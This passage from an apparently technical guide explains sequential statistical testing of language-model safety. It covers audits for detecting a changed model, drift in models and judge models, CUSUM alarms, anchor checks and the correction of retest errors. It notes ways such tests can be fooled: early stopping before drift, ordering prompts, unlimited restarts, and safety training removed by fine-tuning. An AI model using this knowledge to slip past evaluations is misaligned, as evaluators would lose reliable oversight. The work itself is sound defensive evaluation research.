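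The auditor sends each prompt to both versions, and a program scores both replies from 0 to 1. A small neural network, trained only on earlier batches, converts each score into a number between −½ and ½. The betting multiplier is 1 plus the difference between the two numbers. If both versions produce the same distribution of scores, the difference averages zero, so the bets have no expected gain. The auditor declares a change when the money has grown twentyfold. To tolerate small changes, the auditor divides each multiplier by a number slightly larger than 1.

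Richter and colleagues tested three open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. They removed each model's safety training by fine-tuning it on unsafe answers, saving ten versions along the way, and measured the toxicity of the replies. They ran the test 48 times per version, using up to 2,000 prompts each time. For Llama 3, the test detected even the versions closest to the original in almost 80% of runs, and it needed fewer prompts for versions that differed more.

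Comparing each original model with itself, using different random seeds, showed how often each test raised a false alarm. In 24 runs of up to 4,000 prompts per model, the betting test gave one false alarm for Llama 3 and none for Mistral or Gemma. An ordinary significance test, repeated after every batch of 25, gave two for Llama 3, two for Gemma and none for Mistral.

The difference is in the expected direction, but it is based on only one false alarm against four. Even a model with no false alarms in 24 runs could have a true false alarm rate of almost 12%, by the same calculation as for a clean safety test. The mathematical proof is much stronger evidence than this experiment.

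In a version of the test that tolerates small changes, 3 of 24 runs gave a false alarm at two of the settings. Richter and colleagues put the probability of this at no more than 8.6% if the true false-alarm rate is 5%, but that is the probability of exactly three false alarms. The probability of three or more is 11.6%, so the result is even weaker evidence of a fault than they suggest.

Their proof assumes the pairs of scores are independent and identically distributed, so neither the proof nor the experiments show that the audit works with correlated prompts. The betting argument could work under a weaker condition, that each multiplier has an expected value of at most 1 given the past. Repeated prompts would still need the precautions described above.

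The audit is also narrower than a safety test. It can declare a change but can't establish that nothing has changed, so an evaluator should not clear the new version just because the audit ran out of prompts without an alarm. Richter and colleagues add that it isn't designed to find backdoors, harmful behaviours that appear only in response to a rare trigger. An evaluator can use similar bets to check whether a judge has changed.

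### Confidence sequences for benchmark scores

More recent work uses confidence sequences to reduce the number of benchmark questions a model has to answer. *CELEUS* picks the questions whose results seem hardest to predict and uses a cheaper model's predictions for the rest. It corrects each prediction error according to how likely it was to pick that question, so the choice of questions doesn't bias the estimate. In the paper's experiments, it reached the target precision with 54% to 62% fewer evaluated samples than the methods it was compared with.

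In a preliminary paper from July 2026, *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Hsu and Shekhar use the records of earlier models to predict which questions a new model will answer correctly. After each answer, they update the predictions and choose the next question to narrow the interval as fast as possible. Wrong predictions slow the narrowing but don't invalidate the interval.

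Hsu and Shekhar compare betting directly on the predicted probabilities with betting on an estimate of the overall score that uses each result to correct the predictions. The first method did better in most cases when they gave it the true probabilities, and the second was less sensitive to wrong predictions.

All their tests used synthetic data. Choosing questions uniformly at random often worked as well as the more elaborate methods, and sometimes better. With the second way of betting, uniform random choice was competitive on all five types of data.

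The limit on the stakes helps explain this result. When the method rarely picks a question, it has to give that question's result a large weight, so the stakes must be small enough that a single surprise can't wipe out the bettor. For a candidate score of 5%, giving the least likely question a tenth of its probability under uniform sampling makes the largest permitted bet between five and ten times smaller. Even knowing the true probabilities didn't prevent this loss in their experiments.

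For safety tests, this is a good reason to start with uniform sampling. The savings in these papers may not carry over, because Hsu and Shekhar aimed for intervals 5 to 15 percentage points wide, and even a 5-point interval is wider than the gap between 1% and 5%. Their analysis also assumes that results on different questions are independent.

Ota, Iwase and colleagues (2026), in *CITE*, instead use e-processes to certify that a chosen answer is the one a model gives most often. They limit the chance of a false certificate no matter when sampling stops, and note that the most common answer may still be wrong. Such a certificate would be too weak for a safety test, because refusal is the most common response even for a model that writes the phishing message 49% of the time.

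## When the model or the judge changes during testing

A safety test can take an hour or several weeks. During the test, the provider may update the model, a server setting may change, or a new version of the judge may start scoring the answers. Drift is any change over time in the failure rate or in how failures are scored. It can make the result of a sequential test misleading even when every trial uses a new prompt, because the test may stop before the change happens.

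### Where drift comes from

The most obvious cause is an unannounced update. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) lists several kinds, including further training, quantization (storing the model's weights less precisely to save memory), distillation (training another model to imitate the original) and a new system prompt (the instructions a model receives before each conversation).

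Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) point out in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* that many providers offer versions with fixed names, but users have no practical way to check that the model behind a name stays the same. They sent the letter "x" every hour for more than four months to 189 endpoints (addresses at which ten providers serve models) and recorded the probabilities of the most likely first tokens. These probabilities fluctuate a little even when nothing has changed, so the method looks for shifts in their averages. It found 37 probable changes. Fireworks had the highest rate, about 2.2 changes per endpoint per year. At that rate, a safety evaluation that lasts a day has a 0.6% chance of spanning a change, and one that lasts a month has a 17% chance. The method detects very small changes to a model, but it doesn't show whether a change affects refusals.

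Changes to safeguards or serving settings can alter a model's answers even when the model itself stays the same. Chauvin and colleagues cite three incidents in 2025 in which a modified system prompt reached users of the chatbot Grok on X. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes an error that, in August 2025, sent 0.8% of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers configured for much longer inputs. A routine change in load balancing later raised the share to 16% in the worst hour, and follow-up requests tended to go to the same wrong server. Anthropic's evaluations missed the drop in quality that users were reporting.

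That report covers answer quality and has no safety figures, but the same arithmetic would apply. If misrouted requests had failed a safety test 9% of the time and all others 1%, the overall failure rate would have risen from 1.06% to 2.28%. An evaluator whose requests all went to the wrong servers would have measured 9%.

A second case, from March and April 2026, shows that drift can affect one product but not another. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces complaints about the company's programming tool to three changes: a lower default setting for how long the model reasons, a bug that kept deleting earlier reasoning, and an instruction to write less. None of them affected the API, through which developers reach the model directly, so an evaluator testing through the API would not have detected the drift that users of the tool experienced.

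If the evaluator presents prompts from easiest to hardest, the failure rate drifts upward even though the model stays the same.

With agents, the growing conversation can have the same effect. Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues (2025), in *When Refusals Fail*, gave agents harmful tasks along with up to 200,000 tokens of filler text. GPT-4.1-nano refused about 5% of the tasks without filler and about 40% with the maximum. Grok 4 Fast's refusal rate fell from about 80% to 10% according to the paper's abstract, or to half its initial rate according to the results section. GPT-4.1-nano also became much worse at harmless tasks, so some of its extra refusals may have had little to do with safety. An evaluator who runs hundreds of trials in one long session could therefore see the failure rate rise or fall.

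Stored memory is harder to study because the agent's tasks usually change as its memory grows. In *Remembering More, Risking More*, Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues (2026) ran an email agent on a real Enron mailbox. Violations such as leaking private information accumulated with or without memory, because the emails became more sensitive. To isolate the effect of memory, the researchers saved a copy of it after every 200 interactions and tested the agent with each copy on the same 40 probes, without storing the probes. They counted a violation only if the agent answered the same probe safely without memory.

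In two simulated offices, memory systems that search widely through old material reached violation rates of 30% to 50%, while one limited to recent material mostly stayed between 10% and 20%. The stress-test probes came from inputs that had already caused violations in a pilot run. Randomly chosen probes produced lower violation rates but the same upward trend. Shuffling the earlier interactions did not remove the trend, so the amount of stored material probably matters more than its order.

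Finally, the judge can change partway through testing. Early and late trials are then no longer comparable, as they would be if the same scoring error affected every trial. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, Zhang and Yang (2026) had three judge models and their successors score the same research proposals. One successor was more lenient and another possibly stricter. The third, Mistral-Small 3.2, gave 93% of the proposals the same score, although it still wrote a specific justification for each.

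### How early stopping hides a change

Consider a session planned for 144 trials, in which the model fails 1% of the time in the first half and 9% in the second. The average is 5%, which the running plan treats as unacceptable. But Wald's test clears a model at trial 72 if it has not failed by then, and the probability of that is

0.99⁷² = 48.5%.

The test clears a few runs with one early failure at trial 112, which brings the total cleared to 49.3%. If the failure rate stayed at 5%, the test would clear the model in the same session only 3.7% of the time.

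If the model instead fails 9% of the time in the first half and 1% in the second, the sequential test clears it in only 0.6% of sessions. A fixed-size test that runs all 144 trials and allows two failures clears it 2.1% of the time in either order. When the 1% half comes first, the sequential test wrongly clears the model because it stops before the second half, where nearly all the failures that would have prevented clearance occur.

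### What the evaluator wanted to know

Whether that clearance is a mistake depends on what the evaluator wanted to claim. At trial 72, the claim could be about any of four quantities, which are equal only if nothing ever changes.

| Claim | Value at trial 72 | What can support it |
|---|---|---|
| The average rate in the trials run so far | 1% | A confidence sequence for the running average, or a betting test with a fixed stake |
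| The average rate in the whole planned session | 5% | A fixed-size test that runs every trial, or a sequential test with prompts in random order if only the prompts differ |
| The rate now | 1%, but 9% from the next trial | A test on recent trials together with a change detector, both with some delay |
| The rate in later use | Unknown | No test by itself |

Wald's test assumes a constant rate, which makes the first three claims the same. When the rate varies, the conservative version of the test still supports the first claim, because that version is equivalent to betting with a fixed stake. A clearance at trial 73 is then correct about the first 73 trials, but it would be a mistake to apply it to the remaining 71.

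Trials run before the verdict do not sample later use. The provider can change the system prompt an hour after the verdict, and users may hold longer conversations than the evaluator did or try requests that nobody has thought of yet. Running more trials before the verdict gives a more precise estimate of how the model behaved during testing, but it does not prevent these changes. To extend the verdict to later use, the evaluator needs a reason from outside the data, such as a commitment that the tested version will stay in place, or has to keep sampling after release.

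### Precautions before testing

Putting the prompts in random order removes drift caused by differences in prompt difficulty. If 72 of the 144 prompts have a 1% failure rate and 72 have a 9% rate, shuffling them instead of running the 1% prompts first lowers the chance of clearance at trial 72 from 48.5% to 2.4%. Shuffling requires no extra trials, but it does not help if the model itself changes at trial 73, because every prompt from then on goes to the changed model.

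Spreading the trials over time makes such a change easier to notice. Running them in small batches over a week covers both busy and quiet hours, whereas a ten-minute test covers only one state of the servers. A longer test is also more likely to span an update. This complicates the verdict, but it is better than finishing just before the update and missing it.

A minimum duration prevents the test from stopping too early to benefit from the spread. If the evaluator clears no model before trial 144, the model in the example has a 0.5% chance of clearance at that point. The minimum lengthens the test for an ordinary 1% model, which has a 58% chance of clearance at trial 144 and otherwise needs more trials. The evaluator can still flag a model at any time. A change can still come just after the minimum, however long it is.

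Pinned versions, meaning fixed names for particular releases of the model and the judge, rule out announced updates. They give less protection against changes in serving, since the misrouted requests at Anthropic were all for Sonnet 4. Evaluators can also fix the software and settings if they run the model or the judge on their own hardware, which is often possible for the judge but rarely for a company's newest model. Similarly, when testing an agent, they can restore the same saved memory before each trial, or test at several memory sizes and report each result separately.

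Resending a fixed set of prompts at intervals can reveal changes in a model's behaviour. *RADE* (2026), a framework for deploying language models, recommends testing each update on such a set and on a fresh one, and measuring the share of requests whose outcome changes between versions. When outputs are random, some outcomes will change even if the model has not. For example, a model with a 5% chance of failing each prompt will give different outcomes in 2 × 0.05 × 0.95 = 9.5% of pairs of runs. The evaluator should therefore first compare the old version with itself to get a baseline.

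### Detecting a change with CUSUM

Wald's score is slow to register a change for the worse. During a run of good results it falls below zero, and later failures have to make up that deficit before the score can approach the upper boundary. In 1954 the Cambridge statistician E. S. Page proposed CUSUM (short for cumulative sum), which avoids the deficit. The score changes by the same steps as Wald's, but the evaluator resets it to zero whenever it would drop below zero, and raises an alarm if the score reaches a threshold.

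The table shows a run with failures at trials 30, 80, 95 and 101. The failure rate rises at trial 73, and the alarm threshold is 4.

| Trial | Result | Wald's score | CUSUM score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | Failure | 0.41 | 1.61 |
| 72 | Non-failure | −1.32 | 0 |
| 80 | Failure | 0.00 | 1.61 |
| 95 | Failure | 1.03 | 2.64 |
| 101 | Failure | 2.44 | 4.04 (alarm) |

CUSUM raises an alarm at trial 101, when Wald's score is still below its upper boundary of 2.94. The last trial with a CUSUM score of zero also gives a rough estimate of when the change happened. Here that is trial 79, slightly after the actual change.

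Because CUSUM never stops by itself, it will eventually raise a false alarm on any model that sometimes fails. Its users therefore judge it by the average number of trials before an alarm, not by a total error probability. With a threshold of 4 and independent trials, this average is about 3,450 at a steady failure rate of 1%. If the rate rises while the score is at zero, the alarm comes after an average of about 87 more trials when the new rate is 5% and about 39 when it is 9%. A higher threshold gives fewer false alarms but longer delays.

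These averages are unreliable when trials are correlated. Three consecutive failures take the score from zero to 4.83, so a prompt that always fails triggers an alarm if it is sampled three times in a row, even if nothing has changed. To detect an improvement, the evaluator needs a second score with the signs reversed, which takes at least 97 non-failures to reach 4.

Running CUSUM alongside Wald's test doesn't help in the 144-trial session if Wald's test stops at trial 72, because there is no change to detect yet. The evaluator also has to set a minimum duration or keep monitoring after the verdict.

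In the June discussion paper *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, Xie (2026) proposes making this kind of change detection a routine part of running language models. Each interaction, including any feedback or tool output, yields a score for the property of interest. An alarm goes off when a statistic calculated from the scores passes a threshold, which is set to control false alarms under reference conditions. Xie adds that the usual model, with one distribution before the change and another after it, is often too simple. Each turn in a chat depends on earlier ones, so the monitor may need to look for a change in how each score depends on the past. The paper reports no experiments, and the evaluator must still choose the score and the reference conditions.

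### Telling a changed model from a changed judge

An alarm shows that the scores have shifted but not why. A stricter judge makes an unchanged model look worse, and a more lenient one can hide a real decline. Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, tries to separate changes in the model from changes in the judge by using anchors, a fixed set of items that people have already labelled.

Li considers a company that monitors its own product. A cheap judge scores every answer, an expensive one scores a sample, and a betting test raises an alarm when the average quality falls. The expensive judge also regularly rescores a randomly chosen anchor, an answer that never changes and has a fixed human label. The average gap between the judge's score and the label can therefore shift only if the judge changes. A second betting test tracks this gap, with a separate bettor for each scoring criterion and each direction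 of change. With five criteria there are ten bettors, and the test raises an alarm when any of them multiplies its money by 100. This threshold limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm to 10%.

The two tests together give one of three results:

- "Judge", if the anchors raise an alarm before the main test does or within a set number of items after it. Li calls this period the guard window.
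- "System", if the main test raises an alarm and the anchors stay quiet until the window has passed.
- "None", if neither raises an alarm.

The window is necessary because a stricter judge also lowers the product's scores, and the main test may detect this before the anchors do. A system alarm is therefore trustworthy only if the anchors would have shown the effect of a stricter judge by the end of the window.

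Li tested the method on 1,498 answers from AI assistants and 1,498 summaries. Each simulated stream had 1,200 items, with the change at item 300, and Li ran 60 streams per condition. The main configuration used 200 anchors, and the judge scored one anchor after every fifth item.

In one test, the judge was switched from Gemini 3.1 Pro to Gemini 3.5 Flash, which raised most average scores by 0.02 to 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1. The method correctly attributed the change to the judge in all 60 streams of assistant answers and in 50 of the 60 streams of summaries. With 50 anchors and one anchor scoring every 20 items, it detected the judge change in only 4 of the 60 streams of each type. It never attributed the change to the product, but Li notes that this is partly automatic, because the main test detects only falling scores and the new judge raised them.

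The harder case was an instruction to score more strictly, which lowered most averages by 0.04 to 0.23. Half of the 120 streams in each dataset also contained a real decline in the product. With a guard window of 50 items, the method wrongly blamed the product in 29 of the 120 streams of assistant answers and in 5 of the 120 streams of summaries. A window of 300 reduced these to 10 and none. (The abstract gives the last result as 240 correct out of 240, but the table contains 120 streams.)

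When both the model and the judge had changed, "judge" counted as the correct answer. This convention is sensible for a dashboard, but a safety evaluator has to remember that the model may also have become worse when there is a judge alarm.

Li also ran two older methods on the anchor scores. The rolling z-test repeats an ordinary significance test on the most recent scores after every new one. Page–Hinkley is a relative of CUSUM, and Li calibrated its threshold on separate streams without drift. In the table, the first figure in each pair is for assistant answers and the second is for summaries. The last two columns refer to the switch of judge.

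| Method | False alarms without drift | Change detected | Median delay in items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Betting test | 3%, 3% | 97%, 83% | 498, 555 |
| Rolling z-test | 75%, 67% | 73%, 83% | 130, 168 |
| Page–Hinkley | 8%, 3% | 8%, 40% | 555, 550 |

The z-test looks fast, but it raises alarms on most streams in which nothing changes. Even in streams with a change, 16 and 10 of its 60 alarms came before the change. These false alarms are another example of the problem of repeated looks. Li calls the rolling z-test the industry default but cites no survey of what companies do. The exact percentages depend on the length of the stream and the window.

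The betting test gains reliability by taking longer. Its median delay is about 500 items, or about 100 anchor scores. In the running example, Wald's test would usually have ended long before then, so a short safety test should score a large batch of anchors at the start and again before any verdict.

Li used ordinary answers with graded scores, but anchors for a safety test should include both known failures and known safe answers. If the anchors resembled the trials of a model that fails 1% of the time, the evaluator would need about 500 scorings to check five failures. With known failures in the set, scoring five of them has a 97% chance of exposing a judge that has begun to miss half of all failures. The safe answers help catch a judge that has become too strict. The evaluator should track the two groups separately because errors in one can cancel errors in the other. In a set that is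 half failures, a judge that misses 10% of the failures and wrongly marks 10% of the safe answers as failures has the same average gap as a perfect judge.

Anchors have other limits. Li's test pools all topics, so it has less power to detect a judge that changes on only one topic. The human labels also become outdated if people revise what counts as a failure. And anchors can exaggerate a change. One of Zhang and Yang's judges, the new version of Gemma, was stricter by 0.30 standard deviations on the anchors but by only 0.11 on ordinary proposals, a difference small enough to be chance.

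### What to do after an alarm

The first step is to stop sampling and defer. Xie's paper lists recalibration, a fallback system, an audit, human review and suspension of a feature as possible responses. It adds that old guarantees may no longer hold and may need to be rebuilt under the new conditions. In a safety test, the evaluator should therefore not combine trials from before and after the change into one verdict.

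Next, the evaluator has to score the anchors again and check version names, settings and the provider's notices to find out what changed, because that determines which data remain usable.

| What changed | Existing data | Next test |
|---|---|---|
| The judge | The stored answers are still good, but the labels are not comparable | Score all the answers again with one checked judge |
| The model, its safeguards or its serving | Earlier trials describe a version that is no longer in use | Start again at zero with the new version |
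| The difficulty of the prompts | The labels are valid for the prompts already used | Shuffle the full list and start again |
| An agent's context or memory | The session counts as one trial | Start again, restoring the same state before each trial |
| Unknown | Keep the data for the investigation, without a verdict | Wait until someone finds the cause or the anchors and settings are stable |

A changed judge takes the least work to handle, because the model doesn't have to answer again. Zhang and Yang propose checking a new judge with about 200 calls on labelled items before relying on it. If the new judge can no longer tell good items from bad, the evaluator should not use it. If it ranks items differently, the old items need new scores. If all scores have moved up or down together, a correction is enough. For pass-or-fail labels, this correction requires new estimates of how often the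 judge misses failures and how often it marks safe answers as failures. Scoring everything again is simpler, and is probably the better choice with a few hundred short answers.

After a change in the model, the new test should use only trials after the alarm. It should leave out the trials between the estimated change point and the alarm, because the evaluator chose that point by looking at the failures. In the CUSUM example, these are trials 80 to 101, which begin and end with a failure and contain three failures in 22, or 14%, although the true rate is 9%. A test that included them would start out biased toward flagging the model. The one exception is when an independent record, such as a release log, gives the time of the change. The new test can then use all the trials since that time, because the results played no part in choosing it.

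Like other reasons for deferring, the drift rule has to apply equally whichever verdict the test is close to reaching. Each restart gives a bad model another chance to be cleared, so the plan has to limit the number of restarts and count them all towards the permitted error.

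## Testing again, checking the plan and reporting the result

The error limits in the plan apply to one test of one model for one behaviour. But a developer may ask for a second test, release a new version or need verdicts on many behaviours. Each of these changes how often someone ends up with a wrong verdict.

### Starting afresh

Suppose a model fails 5% of the time and its developer gets five independent attempts, each with a 5% chance of false clearance. The chance that at least one attempt clears the model is

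1 − 0.95⁵ = 23%.

After 14 attempts the chance is above one half, and with no limit on attempts the model will eventually pass.

The evaluator can keep the total at 5% by dividing it among the attempts. If the plan allows five attempts, each gets 1%, and the conservative version of Wald's test then needs 112 trials without a failure instead of 73. If the number of attempts isn't known in advance, the first can get 2.5%, the second 1.25%, and each later one half of the one before. A model with no failures then needs 90 trials on the first attempt, and each later attempt needs about 17 more than the previous one.

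These figures assume that the developer can try again after a flag. If flags are final and only a deferral leads to a new attempt, the risk depends on the deferral rule. With a cap of 112 trials, the test clears 3.7% of 5% models and flags 74.0%. If the evaluator starts afresh after every deferral until there is a verdict, 3.7/(3.7 + 74.0), or 4.8%, of these models eventually pass.

Now suppose the evaluator defers as soon as a second failure makes it impossible to clear the model before the cap. The test still clears 3.7% of models with a 5% failure rate, but it flags only the 5.7% that fail twice in the first eight trials. If deferred models can be retested from scratch without limit, 39% of these bad models eventually pass. Each attempt stays within the 5% limit on clearing bad models, but most of the models that would have been flagged are now tested again.

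### Extending the test or carrying evidence forward

An evaluator who has more budget after a deferral can instead continue the same test, keeping the old score and boundaries. This is Wald's test without a cap, so the false clearance rate is at most 4.99% no matter how often or why the evaluator extends it. The model, the definition of a trial and the judge have to stay the same. If the test continues, a model with two failures at trial 112 needs 40 more non-failures to be cleared, whereas a fresh start would take at least 72 trials.

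Extending a fixed-size test raises the false clearance rate. An evaluator might begin with the 59-trial test that allows no failures, extend it to 93 trials if there is one failure, and to 124 if there are two. Each of these tests alone has a false clearance rate of at most 5%, but the combined rate is 7.5% after the first extension and 9.3% after the second.

An e-process can carry evidence from one study to the next. After two failures in 112 trials, the bettor who doubts that the model fails at least 5% of the time has $3.74. A second evaluator can start with that amount and needs 41 trials without a failure to reach $20. Losses also carry over, so after four failures in 112 trials the bettor has 14 cents and needs 121 trials without a failure. Resetting the bettor to $1 discards the evidence from the first study.

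*Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024) calls deciding from past results whether to run another study "optional continuation", to distinguish it from optional stopping within one experiment. *Safe Testing* (2019) proves that the error limit holds under any rule for continuing that uses only past results, even if the person reading the evidence doesn't know the rule. This includes the most aggressive rule, which is to keep running studies until the combined evidence reaches the threshold.

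The main condition, given for clinical trials in *The Anytime-Valid Logrank Test* (2020), is that every study tests the same null hypothesis. If the first study uses English prompts and the second uses French ones, multiplying their results tests the claim that the model fails at least 5% of the time in both languages. If the bettor reaches $20, the evidence shows that the failure rate is below 5% in at least one language, but not which one.

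### New versions of a model

The same reasoning rules out carrying winnings from one model version to the next. If the bettor had $19.48 when the developer replaced the model, a single non-failure from the new version would clear it, even though the evaluator would have almost no evidence about the model users will get.

A small change in an average score can also hide large changes in the results on individual test items. *What Aggregate Scores Miss* (2026) cites a study of model updates in which 21% to 28% of test items reliably changed their result. Running each item once missed 42% of the items that had changed and wrongly reported a change in 25% of those that had not. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) reports a small manual check in which database code written by Claude Sonnet 4 passed every test one day and failed a security test the next. The paper suggests that an unannounced infrastructure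 change may have been the cause, but ordinary randomness could also explain one pass followed by one failure.

The evaluator can still use old data to design the new test, by estimating how strongly answers to the same prompt are correlated, setting the cap, or choosing the bettor's stake. For example, if the old version failed 0.2% of the time, raising the stake from 80% of the money to 96%, the best stake for that rate, reduces the number of trials a clean model needs from 73 to 61. If the new version is worse than the old one, the test will probably take longer, but the limit on false clearance still holds because the evaluator chose the stake before seeing any new results.

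To compare two versions of a model directly, the evaluator should have the same judge score both sets of answers. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) tested five pairs of older and newer judge models on student essays, and in every pair the two judges differed in how severely they marked.

Reusing prompts creates a different problem, because a developer who learns how each version did can adjust the next one to the test. In *Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse*, Feng, Pennello and colleagues (2022) study this problem for medical software, where collecting a new test set for every update may be impractical. Earlier methods report only coarse results to the developer and apply a Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted error rate by the number of tests.

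The number to divide by can be large. If the developer learns only "pass" or "fail" and may react differently to each, there are two possible second versions, four possible third versions, and 31 possible versions in total over five rounds. Procedures by Feng, Pennello and colleagues account for the similarity between versions and approve substantially more good updates within the same error limit. For a language model, it is usually simpler to draw new prompts that the developer has not seen.

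Each version also needs to meet a fixed standard. *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (2019) describes "bio-creep", in which repeated approvals let performance gradually worsen. If every version is allowed to be half a percentage point worse than the previous one, a 1% failure rate can reach 5% after eight updates. Comparing each version with *p*₁ instead prevents this, but occasional false clearances still happen. A developer who submits ten bad versions has a 40% chance of getting at least one cleared.

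### Several behaviours at once

A safety evaluation may test 20 behaviours, including phishing, and clear the model only if all 20 tests clear it. A clearance is false if the model fails at least 5% of the time on some behaviour. The test for that behaviour wrongly clears the model with probability at most α, here 5%, and requiring the other 19 tests to clear it as well cannot raise that probability. The limit α therefore needs no correction for the number of tests.

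False alarms do add up. If each test has an independent 5% chance of flagging a good model, the chance of at least one false alarm is

1 − 0.95²⁰ = 64%.

In the running example, where overshoot brings the actual false alarm rate down to 2.9%, it is roughly 45%.

*Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics* (Schultzberg, Ankargren and Frånberg, 2024) reaches the same conclusion about product changes at Spotify. The company releases a change only if none of its "guardrail" measures gets worse by more than a set margin. The guardrail tests need no correction for the risk of approving a harmful change, but do need one for the risk of rejecting a good change.

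Applying a Bonferroni correction to β, by dividing it by 20, limits the overall false alarm rate to about 5%. A clean model then needs 73 trials per behaviour instead of 72. Flags are slower, because a model can't be flagged before its fourth failure. By Wald's formula, the average test of a model that fails 5% of trials grows from 64 trials to 133. Many evaluators would correct α instead out of habit, but lowering α to 0.25% raises a clean model's requirement to 145 trials per behaviour without better protecting good models from false alarms.

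The right correction depends on how the tests lead to a decision.

| Decision | Error that grows with the number of tests | Correction for 20 tests |
|---|---|---|
| Release the model only if all 20 behaviours clear | False alarm | Divide β by 20 |
| Try 20 system prompts and release the model with any one that clears | False clearance | Divide α by 20 |
| Make a separate decision about each behaviour | Neither, for any single decision | None |

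The second row is easy to miss because the developer may see the trials as ordinary product development. If all 20 system prompts leave the model with a 5% failure rate, there is a 64% chance that at least one will pass.

On the third row, *Inconsistent multiple testing corrections* (2024) argues that a claim about one hypothesis needs no correction just because someone tested others. That seems right for separate decisions. But if a developer advertises only the behaviours that cleared, readers need to know how many others the evaluator tested.

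*p-Hacking Inflates Type I Error Rates in the Error Statistical Approach* (2026) notes that when every test has to succeed, researchers may even loosen the limit for each test to make success more likely. This would be dangerous in a safety evaluation, because a model might never fail on 19 behaviours but fail 5% of the time on the twentieth, and all the protection would then come from one test.

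Deferrals also add up when an evaluator tests many behaviours. With a cap of 112 trials, a model that fails 1% of the time on each of 20 behaviours is cleared on all 20 in only about one in 700 evaluations, assuming independent tests. A model that fails 0.1% of the time on each is cleared on all 20 in 90% of evaluations. The evaluator needs a higher cap or has to accept that only models with failure rates well below *p*₀ will pass without review.

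### Checking the plan by simulation

Before querying a model, an evaluator can test the plan on artificial results with a known failure rate. A program generates failures and non-failures at that rate, applies the boundaries and the deferral rule exactly as written, and records the outcome. With 10,000 runs per scenario, an estimated error rate of 5% has a standard error of about 0.2 percentage points.

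The scenarios should include failure rates below, inside and above the indifference zone. They should also include repeated prompts, a change halfway through, and a judge that makes mistakes, since each of these could break the assumptions. For each scenario, the evaluator records the number of trials, the shares cleared, flagged and deferred, and the share of wrong verdicts.

The running plan with a cap of 112 is small enough to calculate exactly, so readers can also use the table to check simulation code.

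| Scenario | Cleared | Flagged | Deferred | Average trials | Wrong among verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rate 0.5% | 90.3% | 0.3% | 9.4% | 84 | 0.3% |
| Rate 1% | 72.1% | 2.2% | 25.7% | 91 | 3.0% |
| Rate 2.5% | 27.0% | 24.0% | 49.0% | 92 | Neither verdict is an error |
| Rate 5% | 3.7% | 74.0% | 22.3% | 65 | 4.8% |
| Rate 10% | 0.1% | 99.3% | 0.6% | 29 | 0.1% |
| 5% of prompts always fail, three answers each | 29.2% | 64.5% | 6.3% | 47 | 31% |
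| Rate 1% for 56 trials, then 9% | 13.2% | 65.2% | 21.6% | 89 | 17% |
| Rate 5%, judge misses half of the failures | 27.0% | 24.0% | 49.0% | 92 | 53% |
| Rate 1%, judge marks 2% of safe answers as failures | 18.8% | 34.5% | 46.7% | 88 | 65% |

The drift row counts clearance as an error because the average over the planned session is 5%.

Testing with repeated prompts clears almost eight times as many bad models as testing with independent ones. It also needs fewer trials and sends fewer cases to review, so an evaluator who looked only at those two numbers would prefer it. If any scenario breaks a limit, the evaluator can change the plan or remove the cause, for example by using a new prompt for every trial, and then run the simulation again.

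In *E-values for Adaptive Clinical Trials*, Sokolova and Sokolov (2026) simulated a trial comparing two treatments, with 20 looks at the data. Stopping on a 97.5% posterior probability gave a false positive rate of about 13.5%, and bringing the rate down to 2.5% required a threshold of about 99.8%. Among the rules that met the 2.5% limit, a group sequential test detected a real effect 86.1% of the time, a betting test 72.3% and the Bayesian rule with the higher threshold 68.8%. The betting test did better than the group sequential test when monitoring was continuous. They also warn that a poorly chosen stake can leave a betting test with very little power, so the choice of stake should be checked by simulation too.

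A plan that passes can then be tried on real data. AISI suggests introducing its optstop program in three stages. The evaluator first applies the stopping rule to a completed evaluation, then runs a new evaluation in full while the program records where it would have stopped, and finally lets the program stop trials. The same stages would suit a safety test, although a few real runs aren't enough to show that a false clearance rate is below 5%.

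### Errors among the decided cases

The limit α applies to the share of bad models that the test clears, not to the share of cleared models that are bad. Bayes' rule connects the two. Let π be the share of submitted models that fail 5% of the time, and suppose the rest fail 1% of the time. With the cap of 112, the share of cleared models that are bad is

0.037π / (0.037π + 0.721(1 − π)).

If 800 of 1,000 submitted models are bad, the test clears about 30 of the bad ones and 144 of the 200 good ones. So 17% of the cleared models are bad, even though the test clears only 3.7% of the bad models, which is within its limit. If half of the submitted models are bad, 4.9% of the cleared models are bad, and if one in ten is bad, the figure is 0.6%.

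A clearance divides the odds that a model is bad by 0.721/0.037, or about 19. Readers can apply this factor to their own estimate of the odds if the report gives the chance of clearance for both good and bad models.

Deferral can raise the share of wrong verdicts even when every model is bad. Under the rule that defers after a second failure, only 9.4% of the 5% models get a verdict, and 39% of those verdicts are clearances. Repeated fresh starts also give 39%, because in both cases the deferred runs are excluded and the share depends only on the ratio of clearances to flags.

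### Official guidance and what to report

Many published evaluations leave out even basic information about uncertainty. *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* (2026) reviewed evaluations of AI in hiring and found that 21 of 28 reported results had no measure of variability.

Official guidance on this is recent and mostly concerns capability tests. In January 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published AI 800-2, a draft on automated benchmark evaluations. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes the draft's practices as preliminary and voluntary, and gives 31 March as the deadline for comments.

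In February, NIST published a second document, AI 800-3, on statistics. According to NIST's *New Report*, the agency asks evaluators to state their statistical model and its assumptions, and to say whether a score describes the benchmark's questions or the wider population of similar questions. These two interpretations need different intervals. NIST also recommends considering mixed models, which separate differences between questions from randomness in the answers. AISI offers a related Bayesian method, HiBayES, for evaluations with few data points.

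*Best Practice* (2026) comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members include the UK, the US and the EU. It calls for measures of uncertainty, checks of judge models against human labels, and full logs of both the tested model and the judge. It also describes preregistration, in which evaluators agree on the experiments and draft the report before they get access to the model. It excludes refusal testing, measurements of how likely a model is to behave in a certain way, and the interpretation of results, so the phishing test and its verdict are outside its scope.

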